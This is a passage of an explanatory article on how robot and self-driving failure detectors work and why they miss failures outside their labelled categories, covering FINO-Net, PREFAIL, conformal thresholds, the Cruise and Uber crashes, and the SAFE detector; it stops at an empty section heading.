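# Why robot failure detectors miss the failures nobody labelled

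## How a detector built on named failures works

Failure detection means noticing, while a robot works, that something has gone wrong or is about to, such as a gripper closing on air, a cup tipping over or a box sliding off a tray. The robot can then stop, slow down, try again or call a person. Early monitors compared sensor readings with a mathematical model of the robot, while many recent ones learn from recordings. A robot's *policy*, the program that turns its observations into actions, is now also often a network trained on demonstrations, and nobody can tell by inspecting such a network all the ways it will fail.

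Many detectors start from a list of *failure modes*, which are ways a robot can fail, such as missing a grasp or dropping an object. Engineers decide beforehand which ones matter. A failure mode is *annotated* once people or a labelling program have named it and marked it in the data or rules that the detector uses. A failure is *unanticipated* if its kind is neither on the list nor in the training data. How a detector responds to an unanticipated failure depends largely on how it learned to detect the known ones.

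### From sensor to response

A detector built on named failures processes data in steps, and no step can recover information lost in an earlier one. Sensors first record images, sound, forces or joint positions. Software then reduces the recordings to features, which are numbers describing what seems useful, such as how far an object has moved or how loud a noise was, and discards the rest. A classifier, usually a trained network, uses the features to compute a score for each label on its list. The detector compares the scores with a threshold to decide whether to raise an alarm, which triggers a response.

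FINO-Net, short for "Failure Is Not an Option", is no longer current, but it clearly shows the steps from recording to classification. Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2020) used a Baxter, a two-armed humanoid robot, to push, place, stack and pour things on a table. A camera on its head recorded colour and depth, and a microphone on its torso recorded sound. Software discarded frames in which the robot's arm blocked the view, then picked four frames from the arm's approach and four from its retreat. The network processed these frames with convolutional layers (banks of small filters that respond to edges and shapes) and layers that carry information from one frame to the next. A separate branch cut the sound into 32-millisecond windows and described each with 20 numbers. The network then combined the two results and passed them to a final classifier.

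The first dataset held 229 recorded attempts, 82 successful and 147 failed, labelled only as successes or failures. *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures* (Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel, 2023) added 99 recordings, for a stated total of 324, and labelled every failure as one of five types. In a *collision*, the robot disturbs other objects as well as the one it is handling. In a *miss*, it fails to touch or grasp its target. In an *overflow*, the receiving container is full and runs over. In a *spill*, the contents land on the table although the container is not full. In an *overturn*, only the handled object tips over. There were 77 collisions and between 20 and 28 examples of each other type.

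The table gives F1 scores as percentages. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that were correct with the share of real failures it caught.

| Input | Success or failure, first dataset | Success or failure, 2023 | Type of failure, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 84.5 | 76.2 | 65.5 |
| Depth | 84.1 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Sound | 87.6 | 66.4 | 67.9 |
| Colour and depth | 89.0 | 76.9 | 68.0 |
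| All three | 98.6 | 86.6 | 79.6 |

The lower 2023 figures are more trustworthy. In the first round the team kept no separate validation set and reported its highest scores, so 98.6% probably overstates the network's performance. In both rounds the microphone added almost ten points to detection, because a falling object makes an abrupt noise that a handful of sampled frames can miss. Sound could also cause errors. When two containers knocked together during a successful placement, only the version with a microphone misclassified the result. The network also confused overflow with spill, and collision with overturn, since each pair leaves a similar mess on the table. One pass took about 10 milliseconds, but the classifications were most reliable near the end of an action, so the network mostly diagnosed what had already happened.

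Preventing a failure requires an earlier warning than detecting one, and a stricter definition of the failure. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) defines failure as an object falling off a flat tray that a robot arm carries at its maximum joint speed. If the object turns but stays on the tray, the run counts as a success. Only friction holds the object in place, so a slip usually gives some warning of a fall. PREFAIL follows the outlines of the object and tray in two camera views and computes how far the object has shifted and rotated relative to the tray. A network combines this motion with the images, the state of the arm and its own recent estimates, and outputs a risk between 0 and 1.

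The labels behind that number took more work than naming each failure. For each failed run in simulation, the team searched for the last moment at which an emergency stop would still have saved the load. A program replayed the run and applied the stop halfway to the fall. If the load stayed on, the program tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one, halving the interval each time. The team assigned the moment it found a risk of 0.5 and the fall a risk of 1.0, with a smooth curve in between. On the physical robot, people had to do this search by hand.

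With 5,775 simulated runs, the best variant reached a precision (the share of its alarms that were right) of 99.5% and caught 99.5% of the failures. On 254 real runs, the variant with the highest precision reached 94.4% and caught 98.5% of the failures. The scoring was strict, because an alarm after the last useful moment counted as an error. But the test runs came from the same collection as the training runs, so they resembled what the detector had already seen. When Shangguan and colleagues removed relative motion from the inputs, precision in simulation fell to 81.2%, which supports their guess that relative motion reveals a fall.

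PREFAIL slows the arm in proportion to risk, from full speed at zero risk to minimum speed at a risk of 0.5. One run that would have dropped its load after about 0.86 seconds finished safely in 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds in the original plan and at least 1.8 seconds for a uniformly slow run.

Naming a failure helps a robot choose its response. It can retry a missed grasp, for example, but retrying would be a poor response to a spill. *PREFAIL* shows that a failure defined exactly enough can also be avoided. Failures with clear visible signs are the easiest to detect. *Guardian* (2025), a detector built on a vision-language model (a network that reads images and text together), flagged 96% of the attempts in which the robot made no progress and 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, and correctly passed 91% of successful attempts.

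### No label for "none of these"

FINO-Net's network is a *closed-set classifier*: it must answer with one of a fixed list of labels, even when none fits. The reason lies in the last step of the arithmetic. Such a network typically ends with one raw output per label, and a function called softmax converts these outputs into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each output and divides each result by their sum:

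p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Suppose the labels are collision, spill and overturn, and the raw outputs are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41. Softmax therefore gives collision about 79%, spill 18% and overturn 4% (these total 101% because of rounding). The same raw outputs would give the same percentages whether the robot hit a bottle, scorched a tablecloth or dropped a phone into soup. Softmax divides all the probability among the three labels and leaves none for anything else.

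Softmax also discards the overall level of the outputs, which might have been a useful clue. Subtracting 10 from every output gives −8.0, −9.5 and −11.0 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between outputs. The top label can therefore get the same 79% whether the evidence for all the labels is weak or strong.

How a detector handles an unanticipated failure depends on the labels available to it. Inceoglu and colleagues tried two arrangements. In the first, a single network classified each attempt as a success or one of the five failures, so it could label an unanticipated failure "success" and raise no alarm. In the second, one network separated success from failure, and another, trained only on failed attempts, classified the type of failure. This arrangement might well detect an unanticipated failure, but it would then assign it one of the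 five names, and a robot that picks its response by name would act on the wrong one.

Open-set recognition, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes it, aims to classify known categories correctly and reject unknown samples. A simple way to do this is to reject any answer whose top probability is low, but networks often give unknown inputs high probabilities. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that classifiers accepted unknown images close to a known class with high confidence. Stronger image encoders sometimes made the problem worse. Their method, which checks whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class, substantially reduced these false acceptances. They tested it on image collections rather than robots, so the results don't show how often a probability cut-off would fail in a kitchen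 or a warehouse. Adding an "other" label doesn't solve the problem either, because the network learns that label from examples of failures that somebody thought of.

### Four ways to miss a failure

A missing label is only one reason why a detector stays silent or gives the wrong name, and the remedies differ.

A failure may be of a kind that is not on the detector's list. FINO-Net has no label for a cup that cracks as the robot sets it down upright, and PREFAIL's risk value does not cover a box that leaks while sitting still on the tray. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, but its software classified the event as a side impact, so the car moved on. Extending the list helps with the kinds that people add, but lists grow quickly. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, recorded six different failures of one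 policy on the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg: the nut slipped out early or late, sat on the peg at three different tilts, or never left the table. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) states that no one can train an inspection robot to recognise every failure it may meet, and pairs its classifier with a detector for anything unusual.

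A detector can also miss a kind of failure that is on its list if the failure looks different from the training examples. A network trained on spills of dry pasta may not recognise a film of clear water as a spill. FINO-Net had only 20 recorded spills to learn from, all from one robot and one camera position, so it had little chance to learn what spills have in common.

Sometimes no sensor registers the event, and more training examples cannot help. FINO-Net had no force or touch sensors, so if the gripper had silently crushed something behind the robot's own arm, the data would not have shown it. Shangguan and colleagues used two cameras partly because a load that slides along one camera's line of sight hardly seems to move.

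The last case is the hardest to detect, because the robot's behaviour looks normal but it still misses its goal. For example, it picks up the right object, moves smoothly and puts the object down in the wrong place. *Guardian* was weakest on failures of this kind, where the object's final state or position was wrong. It caught 61% of them, compared with 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress. The category had a name and examples, so the gap has little to do with which failures were on the list. A detector needs information about the task's goal and enough spatial precision to register that the result falls short of it.

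### Counting hits and false alarms

Once a detector's threshold is fixed, two rates describe how it performs on a set of *rollouts*, which are recorded attempts by a policy at a task from start to finish. The *detection rate* is the share of failed rollouts that the detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful rollouts that it flags. Either rate alone is easy to perfect. In the PREFAIL experiments, a rival detector trained only on successful rollouts caught 100% of the failures by flagging every rollout, so its false-alarm rate was also 100%. Many papers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts that are not flagged. A detector that flags every rollout or none has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

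AUROC measures how well the scores rank failures above successes, before anyone picks a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. If two failures score 9 and 5 and three successes score 6, 3 and 2, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss failures or raise false alarms if its threshold is badly placed.

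A warning is also of little use if it comes long after *failure onset*, the moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. But speed is not enough without accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that raises the alarm instantly on every rollout has an excellent detection time but is useless.

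The most informative results give all of these together. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, at a median of 10 steps after onset. The alternative caught 95% with 6% false alarms, at a median of 25 steps. The results on a physical robot were much less certain, because there were only eight successful attempts to compare against. The AUROC was 84%, with an interval from 64% to 100%, which is compatible with anything from a mediocre detector to a perfect one.

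### Setting the alarm threshold

PREFAIL's threshold of 0.5 has a physical meaning because its developers identified, in every failed training run, the last moment when stopping the robot would still have helped. Most detectors produce a *failure score* that rises when failure seems more likely, but an engineer can't tell from the score's units where to set the threshold. *Conformal prediction* can set it using only successful rollouts, with a limit on false alarms.

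The constant version uses one number per rollout, its peak score. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the k-th smallest peak score among M successful calibration rollouts. Here k is (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number, and δ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 19 rollouts and a δ of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 peaks. The detector raises the alarm whenever a new rollout's score goes above the threshold.

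The limit holds because a new successful rollout from the same source as the 19 old ones is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all 20 are sorted by peak score from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in 19th or 20th place, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. Since the rule uses the peak score, the limit covers an alarm at any moment of the rollout. The argument assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, so it suits networks whose outputs don't follow a textbook distribution.

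However, the number of successful rollouts restricts how low the false-alarm limit can be set. A limit of 10% requires at least nine successful rollouts, and a limit of 1% at least 99. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of rollouts. Leaving out the added 1 in the formula can also push the false-alarm chance above the limit. With ten rollouts, the plain 90% quantile is the ninth smallest peak, which gives a false-alarm chance of 2 in 11, or about 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected quantile like this and therefore treats its stated level as approximate.

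Scores often start low and climb during a delicate phase even when all goes well, so a constant threshold high enough for that phase can also miss an unusually high score at the start. The time-varying threshold changes over the course of the task. Römer and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, divide the successful rollouts into two groups. They average the scores of one group at each time step to get the normal course of a successful rollout. For each rollout in the other group, they find the largest deviation from that average, in units that may vary over time, and then take a high quantile of these deviations. The threshold at each step is the average plus that quantile multiplied by that step's unit. Using each rollout's largest deviation keeps the threshold valid for the rollout as a whole. Römer and colleagues also tried a simpler threshold that treats every step separately, and it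 raised more false alarms.

The choice of false-alarm limit can make a detector depend on failures again. *Foresight* (2026) builds its time-varying threshold from successful rollouts, but it tries 15 values for the limit, from 2% to 90%, and keeps the one with the best balanced accuracy. Computing balanced accuracy requires failed rollouts, so this choice tunes the detector to the failures used in the comparison. A limit of 90% would also hardly restrain false alarms.

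The limit on false alarms assumes that new rollouts resemble the calibration ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists a changed environment, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as things that break this assumption. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on familiar conditions and then gave real robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, some of their detectors flagged nearly every success as a failure. Even when the assumption holds, the limit is only an average. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that it does not apply to an individual run. An unlucky set of calibration rollouts can also leave the true false-alarm rate above the limit. For the example with 19 rollouts, a short calculation gives about a one in twelve chance that the true rate exceeds 20%.

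The guarantee does not cover missed failures, because its calculation uses no failed rollouts. Suppose a detector's peak score were a random number unrelated to what the robot does. With its threshold set by the rule above, it would still meet the 10% limit on false alarms, but it would catch only about 10% of the failures. Whether a real detector catches more depends on whether its score rises when something goes wrong, and testing that requires failed rollouts.

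## Two self-driving crashes outside the software's categories

Crashes on public roads include failed runs that no laboratory would stage, and investigators sometimes publish moment-by-moment records from the vehicle's software. The records of two crashes are unusually detailed. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In both cases the sensors had detected the person seconds earlier, but the software put what they detected into a category that led to the wrong response.

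Most of what is known about the San Francisco crash comes from Cruise (2024), which released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. Koopman (2024) pieced together the timelines in the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both documents show the company in the best possible light, because Cruise was trying to regain the trust of regulators and the public. Exponent's published analysis also has large redactions.

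### How the Cruise car chose its response

After a collision, the Cruise car could stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the choice depended on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

According to Exponent, the software combined several streams of data and registered a collision when they exceeded a variable threshold. It then estimated the severity from the likelihood of injury and chose how to stop. It classed each object as either a motor vehicle or other large object, or a "vulnerable road user", meaning a person outside a vehicle. Anything it could not identify counted as a vulnerable road user. It could locate the impact only as front, rear, left side or right side.

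In a collision like the one in San Francisco, the car would make an emergency stop if the software classified the impact as "front", but only an "outermost lane stop" if it classified it as "side". In this milder response, the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane holds up other vehicles and may cause another crash. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars blocking streets may also have influenced the design.

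### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, was waiting at a red light with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The Cruise car first detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before it hit her, and classified her correctly. The light turned green about 10 seconds before the impact. She stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection 7.9 seconds before the impact, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The software predicted she would be out of the way in time, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 mph to about 13.5 mph by the time she left its lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

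She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

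The impact threw her onto the Nissan's hood and then its roof, and within a second the Cruise software was losing track of her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had begun to brake by the time she landed. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before it hit her, in response to "occupied space" ahead rather than a recognised pedestrian, and was travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman thinks that comparison is too generous, because the industry promises faster reactions than a human's and the car had just recorded a collision in the next lane.

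The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend. Its left front wheel ran over her after 0.23 seconds. The car stopped at 1.78 seconds and set off again at 1.83 seconds, reaching 7.7 mph with her underneath. A diagnostic triggered another stop at 5.8 seconds, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds, having dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

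### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

The front bumper touched the pedestrian first, so the correct label, "front", was on the list. The software chose the wrong label because it inferred the side of impact from the tracked object's last known position just before contact. It relied on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, for that position. In the last moments, the pedestrian lay too low and too close for the lidar to detect most of her. It could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

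The software had the pedestrian's position wrong, and better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected that. Exponent found that the changing object label did not affect the software's response after the collision, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. A longer list of collision types would not have supplied the missing position measurement either.

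A second error then set the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have had to drive any further to make an outermost lane stop. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a valid stopping point. Koopman argues that any such system must cope with mapping errors, because they are inevitable.

The software's categories, "front", "rear", "left" and "right", describe where something struck the outside of a car, so none of them fit a pedestrian trapped underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle left camera until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It had followed her for more than half a minute before the crash, but it did not use the fact that she had just disappeared from view directly in front of the car.

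Cruise's remote-assistance staff might have made the connection, but they had no time to intervene because the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. They linked to the car within about five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and heard the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over.

### A wheel-speed sensor that had not failed

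Separate software monitored the car's equipment and sorted malfunctions into five "degraded states". In the mildest, the car could finish its shift before going in for service. In the third, it had to pull over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually to a stop, avoiding places such as intersections, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane.

This system ended the dragging by comparing how far the four wheels had turned. After 5.8 seconds, the difference between the left rear wheel and the others was large enough to put the car into a degraded state. According to Quinn Emanuel's account in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was…* (2024), the diagnostic reported a failed wheel-speed sensor, when in fact the left rear wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg. Without that mistaken diagnosis, the car could have continued for up to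 100 feet to find a place to stop.

The accounts of the wheels' motion differ somewhat. Koopman reports that the left front wheel was spinning at 3.8 seconds, when the traction control system also reacted. Exponent says only that the left rear wheel's rotation had drifted from that of the others. Readers of The Autopian objected that Cruise built the car on the Chevrolet Bolt, whose motor drives only the front wheels and so could not have spun a rear one. The pedestrian's leg may have held that wheel back instead, but in either case the wheels were turning at different speeds.

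The sensor was therefore working and correctly measured an abnormality, but the diagnostic mislabelled it because it was designed to look for broken equipment. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. A monitor that looks only for broken parts has no correct label for what Koopman calls a "functional insufficiency", in which every part works as designed but the design does not cover the situation.

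The wheel comparison caught the problem because its designers knew that a car's four wheels should turn by similar amounts in normal driving. They did not have to imagine a trapped pedestrian. But the check was slow, raising the alarm about four seconds after the car had set off again. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, though Koopman notes that it matches the gradual slowdown of the fourth degraded state, and the car took another three seconds to come to rest. The response suited the situation only by luck. If Cruise's engineers had assigned the same fault to the third state, the car would have kept trying to pull over.

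### A pedestrian labelled vehicle, bicycle and "other"

In the Tempe crash, the list that mattered covered types of road user rather than vehicle faults. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software, with a human operator at the wheel to supervise it. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 45 mph when a 49-year-old woman began to push her bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk.

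The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It assigned the object a goal based partly on its label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally expected to continue along that lane. The software predicted likely paths from this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). Whenever the label changed, it stopped using that history.

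The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians and measuring their speed. It never labelled this woman a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to the absence of a crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking.

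| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
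| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Radar first detected the woman, and lidar supplied the later labels. Until the last second and a half, the software treated her as stationary each time it gave her a new label, because it had no past positions to work with. If "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough during that time for a new history to form, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction fitted a person walking across the road. Her successive positions would have shown movement towards the car's lane whatever her label, but the software discarded them each time the label changed.

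At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around an unknown object. By 1.2 seconds before, that plan no longer worked, and avoiding a collision would have taken harder braking than the 7 metres per second squared Uber allowed the software to use, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. The software then entered "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it withheld braking while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

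The pause ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The software then sounded an alert and prepared to slow the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The operator had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down towards where she kept her phone. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

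The labels only partly explain the death. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they show what braking could have achieved but not how reliably Volvo's system would have recognised her at night.

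### Why a list of road users is comparable

Uber's software is comparable to a failure detector because its later steps acted on a name from a short list. A wrong name caused errors in those steps even though the original data contained the evidence needed to correct it. The two differ in what they label, since a wrong label for a pedestrian is an error in perceiving the world, and none of Uber's four labels was a failure mode.

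Uber's list of categories included "other" for objects that fit none of the rest, an option that a closed-set classifier lacks. The label did little good because the software predicted that these objects would stay where they were, which was the least cautious prediction. Cruise instead treated unidentified objects as possible people. Koopman credits that rule with making the car brake for the occupied space in front of it after it had lost track of the pedestrian. The safety benefit of a label for unknown objects depends on how engineers program the vehicle to respond to it, and a cautious response will also make the vehicle brake for harmless things.

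### Were these failures merely overlooked?

People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and a person hit by a car can end up underneath it. A critic could therefore say that neither event was truly unanticipated and that ordinary hazard analysis should have found both. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the dangerous situations a machine may meet, estimate how likely and harmful each one is, and decide how to guard against it. On this view, the two companies needed more thorough engineering, and a detector for unknown failures would only have hidden the lack of it.

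For Tempe, the evidence mostly supports the critic. NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed an "anticipated" risk, which included the software's inability to classify a pedestrian crossing away from an intersection and predict their path. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. But NTSB also argued that experimental software will have limitations and that safety depends on backups, such as an attentive operator and Volvo's emergency braking.

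Cruise's crash was harder to anticipate, at least in its exact sequence of events. A second car had to throw a pedestrian into the lane, a raised leg had to mislead the lidar track, and a map error had to make the car move again. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case". On 26 October 2023, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles. Over five million miles, a fleet would have about a 39% chance of such a collision at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate, so road testing alone could easily have missed the problem.

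But a hazard analysis does not have to predict the exact sequence of events. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He proposes that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it. That rule would have kept the Cruise car still regardless of how the pedestrian got there. Engineers would still have to anticipate that a person may be under the car, but that is much easier than anticipating the Nissan, the raised leg and the faulty map.

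The missing categories look more obvious in hindsight than they were to engineers, who had to choose among many possible situations before anything had happened. Remedies for different hazards also conflict. Staying put after a crash protects a trapped person but leaves the car standing in traffic, and Uber introduced its pause before braking to reduce a danger it had identified. But neither difficulty excuses a system that made no allowance for jaywalking.

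The objection therefore shows that someone could have foreseen these crashes, but not that a detector could have handled them. Software is just as unprepared for a danger its engineers overlooked as for one they could not have known about. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because better hazard analysis can add the overlooked dangers to the software's categories. Backups and checks on normal behaviour can also help with dangers that the analysis still misses.

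### What Uber and Cruise changed

Uber's most relevant change was to stop discarding an object's previous positions when its label changed. The new software used all of them to predict the object's path, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. That helps with any moving object the software has trouble classifying, not only a person pushing a bicycle. Uber also removed the one-second pause and let the software brake hard to lessen the impact of a crash it could not prevent. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software was driving, and Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that the two systems would not interfere.

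Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version correctly classified the woman about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The result is encouraging but weak evidence about other situations, because Uber ran the test itself on the crash that had prompted many of the changes. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it limited them to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but tests at that speed provide little evidence about faster roads.

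Cruise took longer to act on the danger than to identify it. The day after the crash, its engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until the cars could better detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. Two senior executives decided that the data did not justify a shutdown. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet.

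On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall of 950 vehicles. It described the defect as an unwanted attempt to pull over, which could follow a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision-detection software and said the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. In effect, it had added the missing failure to the list and given the car a response to it. Cruise did not explain in the recall report how the new software would recognise the situation, or whether it could detect a person who had ended up under the car in some other way.

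NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its driving software remained in use on public roads. The update therefore never had a convincing test in traffic. By Cruise's estimate of how rare the situation was, even the old software could have gone tens of millions of miles without repeating the error, so a similar distance without an incident would not have proved that the new version worked.

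## SAFE and its successors: labelling only success or failure

Cruise's recall added one missing failure to its software's list. Another approach uses no list and trains the detector on recorded attempts labelled only as successes or failures. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector for *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. VLAs will attempt tasks they never practised, but in published tests they succeeded 30–60% of the time on new tasks, compared with 80–90% on familiar ones. Nobody can record enough attempts to train a separate detector for every instruction a user might type.

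### From one label to a score at every step

SAFE needs one label per rollout, 1 if the robot failed the task and 0 if it succeeded. Nobody has to mark what went wrong or when. The detector takes as input the VLA's *internal features*, the numbers in the network's last layer before it converts them into actions. These already combine the camera images, the instruction and the action the robot is about to take, so a very small network can turn them into a failure score.

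Gu and colleagues tried two such networks. SAFE-MLP has two layers and gives each step a value between 0 and 1, independently of earlier steps. Its failure score is the running total of these values. SAFE-LSTM carries information from step to step, and its score stays between 0 and 1. Each adds less than a millisecond per step and usually trains in under a minute.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. For SAFE-MLP, let s(t) be the running total at step t, which can be at most t. The loss for a rollout of T steps is then:

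Failed rollout: (1 − s(1)) + (2 − s(2)) + … + (T − s(T))

Successful rollout: s(1) + s(2) + … + s(T)

Suppose the network gives the four steps of a short rollout the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The running totals are 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.9. If the robot succeeded, the loss is the sum of these totals, 3.3, and training pushes the values down. If it failed, each total is subtracted from its step number, so the loss is 0.9 + 1.7 + 2.0 + 2.1 = 6.7, and training pushes the values up.

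In this formula, the first step's value is part of all four totals, while the last step's value is part of only one. Training therefore gives the most weight to the opening steps of a failed rollout, when the robot has usually done nothing wrong yet. This may be one reason SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of one VLA's simulated failures after the first step. SAFE-LSTM weights every step equally, but its training also applies the rollout's label to all of them.

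A time-varying conformal threshold, set from successful rollouts of the training tasks, then turns the score into an alarm.

### The "failure zone"

Gu and colleagues expected the detector to work on new tasks because failures on different tasks produced similar features. They recorded the features of π0-FAST, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO-10, ten simulated tabletop tasks with several stages each. They then plotted the features with t-SNE, which places similar feature vectors close together on a flat map. Failed rollouts from different tasks ended up in the same region, which they call the "failure zone", even though t-SNE was not given the outcomes. In one rollout, the features stayed outside this zone while the robot worked normally and entered it after the robot dropped a pot.

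A related VLA, π0, also had a failure zone in simulation, but the failures of OpenVLA, an openly released model, formed small clusters scattered across the map. When π0-FAST controlled a physical robot, successes and failures overlapped on the map.

The appendix to *SAFE* links these patterns to how each VLA fails. In simulation, when π0-FAST failed, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved out of the camera's view. When OpenVLA failed, it usually froze or shook in one position. The tasks for the physical robot were more varied, and Gu and colleagues suspect that its failures therefore had no common meaning.

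This explanation weakens the case for a general signal of failure. If a policy keeps failing in the same way, its failures will look alike on every task, and the shared zone may reflect only that one failure mode. But a two-dimensional map can also hide differences in the full data. OpenVLA's failures had no single zone on the map, yet SAFE could still partly separate them from OpenVLA's successes on new tasks.

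### Results on tasks left out of training

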